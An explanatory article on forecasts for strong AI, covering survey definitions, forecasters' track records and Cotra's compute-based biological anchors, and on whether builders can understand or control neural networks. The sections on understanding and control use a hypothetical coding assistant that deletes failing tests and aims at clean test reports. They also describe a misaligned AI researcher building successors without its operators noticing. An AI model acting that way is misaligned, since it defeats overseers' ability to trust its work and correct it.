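# Whether strong AI can be built within a few decades, and whether its builders could understand or control it

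## What is being asked: strong AI, understanding and control

Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI that matches or exceeds capable people across most intellectual work, such as writing software, drafting contracts, planning experiments, and managing accounts. Several companies say they intend to build one. The debate about that plan is mainly about how soon anyone could build such a system, whether its builders would understand how it works inside, and whether they could still control it if they did not.

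The answers to these questions depend loosely on one another. If strong AI arrives early, researchers will have fewer years to learn how it works. Poor understanding may or may not prevent control. People managed horses for thousands of years without a theory of the horse's brain, but people disagree about whether that kind of management would work on a system more capable than its managers. Doubts about control could also delay strong AI, because builders who have them may slow down. Forecasters therefore tend to make their dates conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will automate coding on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

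### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Philosophers know the phrase "strong AI" from a different argument. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used it for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things. He contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. His main target was a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. By following the rules, he produces answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

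Critics answered that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still understand no Chinese. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises Searle's conclusion that programming may make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding. Forecasters of strong AI do not need to settle this dispute, because they ask only about performance, and Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A system could pass every test they have devised without having a mind in Searle's sense. In the debate over control, "understanding" means people's grasp of the machine, whereas Searle meant a machine's grasp of Chinese.

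### The milestones that forecasters use

A definition of strong AI based on performance must specify which tasks count, which people set the standard, and what price is acceptable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records, specifies all three. It also requires the system to be commercially available, and AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the institute's panel agree that it exists. The standard is inconsistent, however, because the main definition sets it at the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote to the same post sets it at top human performance.

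AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks about a broader concept, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, many of whom were asked about this concept. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

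*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which forecasts the pace of AI progress, provides a third set of milestones. It largely drops the term AGI, because people define it so differently, and uses narrower terms instead. Lifland and colleagues define an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone at roughly the point where a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers in the world without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Only TED-AI is a version of strong AI, but the two earlier stages matter because AI that does AI research might shorten the time needed to reach it.

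| Milestone | Defined by | What the system must do | Limit on cost | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks | At most five times the cost of human labour | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Do every task better than human workers, unaided | Cheaper than human workers | Yes |
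| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | Do all of an AI company's coding as productively as its human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | No |
| SAR | AI Futures Project | Choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as skilled as the best one; also qualify as an Automated Coder | 1% of the company's computing power, besides the coding allowance | No |
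| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Any 10% of those jobs at once, on half the country's computing power for AI | No |

Suppose a company builds a system that matches the best experts at every job a person can do from a desk. It has no robot body, and it costs eight times as much to run as the people it could replace. If the country has enough computers, the system is a TED-AI. It is not AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because it costs too much. It is also not high-level machine intelligence, because it costs too much and cannot wire a house, one of the tasks in the AI Impacts survey. If the running cost then falls to half a human wage and the company puts the system on sale, it becomes AGI by the institute's definition without gaining any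 new abilities. It is still not high-level machine intelligence, because it cannot wire a house.

Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast for strong AI by decades, so a date means little without the question behind it. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this ought to arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, but the answers put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and on full automation by 2116, almost seventy years later. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know why. In a later round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the gap was still 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

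### How people build a neural network

The systems behind these forecasts are mostly neural networks, and the question of whether their builders can understand them arises from how they are built. A neural network is a very long calculation made up of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, and adds the results. It then passes on the total, often after a simple step such as replacing a negative total with zero. The stored numbers are most of the network's parameters. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters or more, arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input.

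The parameters begin as random numbers, and the first outputs are noise. Training then corrects the parameters a little at a time. A toy network with a single parameter shows how. It multiplies its input by *w*, its builders want it to turn 2 into 6, and *w* happens to start at 1, so the output is 2. They measure the error as the square of the miss:

(2 − 6)² = 16

Calculus gives the slope of the error, that is, how fast the error changes as *w* changes:

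2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The minus sign means that a larger *w* would reduce the error. The training program raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size, say one hundredth, to 1.16. The output rises to 2.32 and the error drops to about 13.5. After a hundred such steps, *w* is very close to 3, a value that nobody typed in.

A language model learns in the same way on a much larger scale. Its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually followed. The training program uses backpropagation to calculate the slope for every parameter in one sweep, nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training also make small corrections but change the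 target, for example to answers that human raters preferred or to code that passed its tests.

The builders decide how many layers the network has and how these connect, how to measure error, how large each correction should be, and which text to use. Training then sets the values of the parameters. If a finished model forms French plurals correctly, the ability lies somewhere in those values, and no programmer gave it the rule. The values normally stay fixed when the model is in use. Each new input produces its own pattern of intermediate results in the layers, which is called the network's internal activity. Anyone who has a copy of the network can record all of this activity exactly.

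### Four degrees of understanding

A complete record of a system's parts may still explain very little about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push on one another, with nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz was writing about consciousness, while researchers who study the inside of a neural network want a more practical account of what it does and why. Such accounts vary in strength.

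A hypothetical coding assistant, asked to make programs pass their tests, occasionally deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The company that built it knows its layers, its training text and the rule used to correct it during training. This is one kind of understanding, but the company can't use it to predict or explain the deletions. With enough trials, the company could also predict the assistant's behaviour, and might find that it deletes a test in one job out of two hundred, more often when the instructions mention a deadline. To explain a single deletion, an engineer would have to trace it to particular activity inside the network, then check the explanation by altering that activity and seeing whether the deletion goes away. To explain the whole network, the company would need an account of its workings complete enough to determine under what conditions the assistant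 would ever delete a test, including conditions nobody has tried.

People can have one of these degrees of understanding without the others. Sailors used tide tables long before anyone had a sound theory of the tides, and a company could likewise know its assistant's deletion rate precisely without knowing the mechanism. An engineer might fully explain Tuesday's deletion and still fail to predict Wednesday's. The common remark that nobody understands these systems is plainly false of their design. Whether it is true of the other degrees depends on the evidence, which differs for each.

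### Control, and how it differs from alignment

People control a system if they can set what it does, notice when it departs from that, and correct or stop it. The owners of the coding assistant set its conduct through training, instructions and permissions. They can notice departures if they keep a log of changed files and a person or program reads it. They can correct departures by restoring the test, withdrawing the assistant's access or training it again. Any of these three abilities can fail while the others hold. For example, the log may show that the assistant has sent a confidential file to a stranger, which the owners cannot undo, or the owners may have an off switch but not know that anything is wrong.

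Alignment concerns what the system itself aims at. Its "aim" here is the result its behaviour keeps tending towards as circumstances change, which need not imply a mind in Searle's sense. If training rewarded the assistant for passing tests, it may aim at a clean test report rather than the working software its owners wanted, in which case it is misaligned. The owners can still control it, perhaps by locking the test files, as long as it finds no other way to get a clean report. An assistant could equally be aligned but not under its owners' control. If it aimed at exactly what they wanted but had unlimited access and no log, it would serve them well, but they would have no remedy if they had misjudged its aim.

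People on both sides of the debate conflate alignment and control, but the difference affects what their arguments establish. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues argue that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down, that companies are not on track to align one, and that using a misaligned SAR for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They call for a pause or a marked slowing of frontier development. Their first claim is about timing and their second is about alignment. To conclude that disaster would follow, they must also assume a failure of control, in which the operators of a misaligned SAR do not notice what it is building into its successors, or notice too late to stop it. The definition of a SAR gives that assumption some support,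 since a company would by then be willing to do without the human researchers best placed to notice. But the company might still keep them on to check the work.

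## What forecasters expect, and how such forecasts have done

Forecasts published in 2026 for the arrival of strong AI range from 2028 to the end of the century. Most of the later dates come from polls of researchers, and most of the earlier ones from people who founded or run AI companies.

AI Impacts has polled researchers since 2016. They answered its latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, when, as Portfolio points out, the answers were more than eighteen months old. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel more recently, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise a forecast, about 1,800 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). In October 2025 their median forecast was June 2033, and in July 2026 it was October 2032.

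Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His co-founder Shane Legg told the Financial Times in September that he was still "comfortable" with even odds of AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

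| Forecaster | When stated | What has to exist | Date | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work, at a limited cost | 2050 | Assumes arrival before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely |
| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
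| Researchers in AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Assumes that science continues undisrupted |
| The same researchers | December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 | The same |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it | October 2032 | Forecasters select themselves |
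| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028 or 2029 | No probability given |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | "Minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 2028 | 50% chance |

### Why the dates lie decades apart

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than dates without that assumption would be. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057, about seven years later than the panel's date. This estimate is rough because it combines medians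 that may come from different people.

Different definitions can also hide a disagreement. Hassabis and Legg both name 2028, but they are forecasting different things, and on comparable definitions they are several years apart. Legg's minimal AGI would match what most people can do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, which would be 2031 to 2034. Hassabis means something close to full AGI. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that one test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

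80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that the Metaculus question's definition of AGI is too strict in one way and too loose in another. The definition requires skill in robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do most office work might still fail to meet it. It doesn't require long stretches of independent work or original scientific insight, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

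Some forecasters estimate separately when AI will be able to do a kind of work and when people will use it for that work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts even odds on an AI capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. It gives only a 50% chance that such AI will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to. In 2024, Legg stood by even odds on AGI by 2028 but said that putting it to practical use was "decades away" because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024).

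Forecasts of the same event vary with how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. Others gave the chance that it would arrive within set numbers of years, and their answers tended to imply later dates. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the headline year is where the average curve crosses 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

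This method makes very late dates fragile, because they depend on the shape of a curve far beyond the years most people have thought about. Respondents' date for the automation of every occupation was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. A date that moves 66 years over three surveys can hardly reflect a settled opinion. The date for machines that do every task moved only 17 years over the same surveys. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts suspects that differences in definition and wording explain part of the gap between the two milestones. For example, people asked about occupations had to think of particular jobs before answering, including one they expected to be among the last automated.

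Survey results also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts suspects the opposite bias, because the leading companies now publish less at these venues and their staff, who tend to expect faster progress, are probably under-represented. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies.

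A much smaller and more recent poll had very different results. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. AGI here meant an AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. It did not have to do every task or be cheap. The percentages are imprecise because the sample was so small, but nearly half of the respondents chose a date before the end of 2028. A different mix of respondents, a less demanding definition and nearly two more years of progress could all have contributed to the difference from the earlier poll.

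### The dates of company leaders

Company leaders know about their unreleased systems and how much they plan to spend on the next ones. They also gain from predicting early dates, which attracts investors and recruits. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis has acknowledged another motive for some of his urgent language, which was to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

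Hassabis's forecasts have moved back and forth. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, and he repeated that range at Davos a month later. By late spring 2026 he was saying 2030, plus or minus a year. In October he told his profiler, "I'm updating nearer and nearer". His dates did move nearer during 2026, but his latest window overlaps the one he gave in January 2025.

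Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compared Hassabis's Davos and spring statements and sided with the longer timeline. At Davos, Hassabis had said AGI would require a system as creative as Einstein or Mozart and with an athlete's physical skill, and he had called existing systems "nowhere near" that. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, concluded that AGI would not arrive this decade. The comparison shows that the dates are not firm, but some of the movement may come from differing definitions of AGI. The October profile describes AGI as the full cognitive range of the brain and does not mention athletic skill.

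Legg has barely changed his forecast. He first published it, giving even odds by 2028, on his blog in 2011, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, a report on a 2023 interview. He was an obscure researcher then, and most of his field thought human-level AI was very distant, so the interests of a large company can't explain the date. However, his term in 2011 was human-level AI, and "minimal AGI" may be an easier target. He also said in 2023 that he would not be surprised if the decade ended without AGI. An even-odds forecast allows for that, so if 2029 begins without minimal AGI, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast.

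A forecast by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, can be checked sooner. At Davos in January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal, he said that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028.

### The record since 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would converse well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of typed questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from a person. He was about right on memory, since an ordinary desktop computer had roughly that much in 2000, but no program of that time could converse that well. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, was bolder. He wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men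 and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

Two famous failed forecasts prove little, since people may remember them because they were wrong. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of those 95 to a single year and measured how long after the prediction's publication it fell. More than a third of the predictors put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The pattern was much the same for experts and amateurs, and for predictions whose dates had already passed.

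A prediction of about twenty years is convenient because it makes the subject urgent but will not soon be proved wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about today's polls. The AI Impacts respondents gave 2042, which was 18 years ahead, the institute's superforecasters gave 2047, 21 years ahead, and its experts gave 2050, 24 years ahead. All three fall within Armstrong and Sotala's band.

The predicted wait for strong AI in the AI Impacts surveys has shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. It would have stayed fixed if respondents simply said "twenty years" whenever asked. Part of the drop between 2022 and 2023 may come from a change in the sample, because AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. But the predicted date has moved earlier in every round, which suggests that respondents are reacting to events, though late.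 Well-calibrated forecasters should be surprised in both directions about equally often, and these respondents have repeatedly moved their forecasts the same way in response to news since 2016.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds to high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Current polls give almost the same dates, though the earlier survey asked only about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Between 2013 and 2024, the date moved out to 2061 and then back, partly because the pollsters and the question changed.

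Past failed predictions of strong AI are weaker evidence that it is still far off than people often assume. On most of the definitions above, strong AI does not yet exist, so every prediction that it would arrive by 2020 was wrong, and predictions that it will arrive by 2060 cannot be judged yet. The predictions whose dates have passed would therefore all be failures even if the forecasters were skilled and strong AI were now close.

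The long wait does carry some information of its own. Suppose a person in 1956, when AI research began as a field, had no idea how likely success was in any given year and considered every value from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After *n* years of failure, a rule that Laplace devised gives the chance of success within the next *m* years as *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Seventy years have passed since 1956, and 2050 is 24 years away:

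24 ÷ (70 + 24 + 1) ≈ 25%

This calculation treats 2026 as if it were 1966, although companies now spend vastly more money and computing power on the problem, so it is a poor forecast. But it shows that strong AI by 2050 would still be quite possible if seventy years of failure were the only evidence. The long record justifies wide uncertainty and little trust in any single date an expert gives, but it gives no reason to favor a late date over an early one.

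### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to check, and the dates for many have now passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened on each measure. He included his own forecasts, some of which he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

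| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs | Panel medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
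| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on economic output and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He notes that nobody has formally validated the result, which could take years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

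Todd's comparison is biased towards finding underestimates, because he wrote in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. If a score has already passed such a forecast, the forecast was too low, but nobody can yet show that a forecast was too high. Todd says his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be an overestimate. However, timing cannot explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%.

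The misses are also less independent than they look in a table. Todd traces many of his own to one mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster rate held. Anyone who made the same mistake would have been too low on several measures because of one error. The panel's forecast for task length missed partly because panellists did not know the current record. The Forecasting Research Institute told them in April that it stood at 1.5 hours, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

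### Grading AI 2027

One well-known forecast erred in the other direction. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate coding and then AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. It included many checkable figures, and two of its writers checked those for 2025 in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each measure a "pace of progress", which was 1 if events moved as fast as the story and 0.5 if they moved half as fast.

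OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out, and the story predicted that valuations would reach $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI's had reached that figure by October, so the rise took about six months instead of about two, roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, barely up from 72% and far below the predicted 85%.

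Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the measures into categories and averaged across them. They found that progress was between 58% and 66% of the story's pace, which they summarise as roughly 65%. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but they consider these figures a worse guide. The result also depends on the baseline. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

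In February 2026 they calculated that, at a steady 65% of the story's pace, its leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they added that preliminary analysis of newer data put the overall pace nearer 75%. If both figures are averages since April 2025, progress in the first half of 2026 must have run at close to 90% of the story's pace.

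The writers graded their own work, but they published each prediction with its outcome, so others can check the scoring. They should also have expected to score below 100%. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the path its writers thought most likely, and that their median dates were later because progress can be delayed by decades but can come only so much sooner. Progress has therefore been slower than an aggressive scenario but faster than the median expert expected. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, though by November they thought even a SAR likely in 2027 unless the industry slowed down.

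These results justify moving short-range forecasts of test scores and revenue earlier. They also count against dismissing company leaders' forecasts because the leaders have something to sell, since over these 18 months their dates were closer than those of forecasters with no stake. But the results don't show how far to move a date like 2050, because the forecasters who were wrong about test scores were right about employment and output, and most definitions of strong AI concern work more than tests. A forecaster could accept every correction on Todd's list and still keep a date of 2050, but would need some reason to think that abilities the tests don't measure will arrive much more slowly than those they do.

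## Forecasts from computing power, and the case that scale is not enough

Instead of polling people, a forecaster can estimate how much computation it would take to train a strong AI and when anyone could afford that much. The argument has three premises:

1. Some amount of training computation would be enough to produce strong AI with methods broadly like today's.
2. Forecasters can estimate that amount, at least roughly.
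3. Builders will be able to afford it by a certain date.

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Forecasters also use "effective compute", which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms since a reference date. A company that performs twice as many operations, with an algorithm that needs half as many for the same result, has four times the effective compute.

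### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which on her account could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Nobody had built such a system, so Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, could not measure how much computation training one took. She used the human brain instead, which Epoch AI, a research group that studies computing trends, describes as her "proof of concept". The amount of computation that went into "training" the brain is not obvious, so she gave six estimates, which she called anchors.

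For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

She multiplied this by a thousand, partly because neural networks need far more examples than people do. GPT-3, for example, had learned from about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She then assigned less probability to the smallest amounts of computation, reasoning that companies could already afford them and would have built a transformative system if they were enough. That raised the median to 10²⁸.

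The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra took the average ancestor to have a nervous system like a nematode worm's, with 10⁴ operations a second, and supposed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds:

10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Her other four anchors start from the size of the model. She supposed that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of human-speed thought, ten times her figure for the brain. Its training would then take

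operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. The seconds per example are what she called the effective horizon, roughly how long the model has to work before training can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets its correction at once, while one that learns to master new professions might have to work for months or years first. Cotra considered this her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used three horizons. Her median for the middle one, about nine hours or 32,000 seconds, implies roughly 10¹⁴ examples:

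10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The genome anchor also starts from a model that runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second, but one with only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and that human designers might find a similar shortcut.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP, with 2020's algorithms | Cotra's weight |
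|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized set of parameters, about five years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about nine hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
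| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century. To turn these amounts of computing power into a date, she projected chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the resulting median as 2053.

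Cotra has since moved her forecast much earlier. In 2022 she changed her median from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she now had a less capable system in mind. She had pictured one that could do nearly all remote work, but now thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, since the automated researchers could then develop the rest. More recently she told the podcast host Wiblin that she expected AI to automate AI research and development in the early 2030s. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), her blog, she wrote that short-range software forecasts she had made in mid-January already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

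### Why her date came out too late

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, but her large mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks, in which the computation needed to match a fixed score had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She suspected that progress towards a transformative system would be slower, and assumed about 30%. The actual gain for leading AI systems was about 200% a year, or a tripling. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model.

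Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Compounded over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

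Astral Codex Ten takes this as good news for forecasting, since correcting one or two numbers produces a date that now looks sensible. The evidence for that is weak, because strong AI has not arrived and "sensible" here means close to what many people currently believe. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms. A model with that many adjustable parts can produce whatever date is popular at the time. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had complained earlier that the whole forecast, despite its detail, depended on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research thought the forecast overconfident because it treated key growth rates as fixed values. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance that strong AI would arrive as early as the typical median estimate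 today.

### From a training run to a date

Suppose that the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that strong AI needs 10³⁰ effective FLOP, with today's algorithms as the reference. The shortfall is

10³⁰ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2,000

If computation grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple its value, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. The wait is the number of years of 15-fold growth that it takes to reach 2,000:

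log 2,000 ÷ log 15 ≈ 2.8 years

If effective compute grows only fivefold a year, the wait is

log 2,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 4.7 years

At the 10.7-fold rate that Astral Codex Ten reports, it is 3.2 years. So even a large disagreement about growth moves this date by only about two years.

A disagreement about the target can move the forecast much further, as Cotra's anchors show. Her figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so a training run in 2026 counts for more than its raw FLOP. If better algorithms have tripled the effective computation from each FLOP every year for six years, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms (a gain of 3⁶, or 729 times).

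| Target | Remaining shortfall | Wait at 15-fold growth | Wait at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁸ | None | Already passed | Already passed |
| Short horizon, 10³¹ | 27 times | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Genome, 3 × 10³³ | 8,200 times | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 82,000 times | 4.2 years | 7.0 years |
| Long horizon, 10³⁸ | 270 million times | 7.2 years | 12.1 years |
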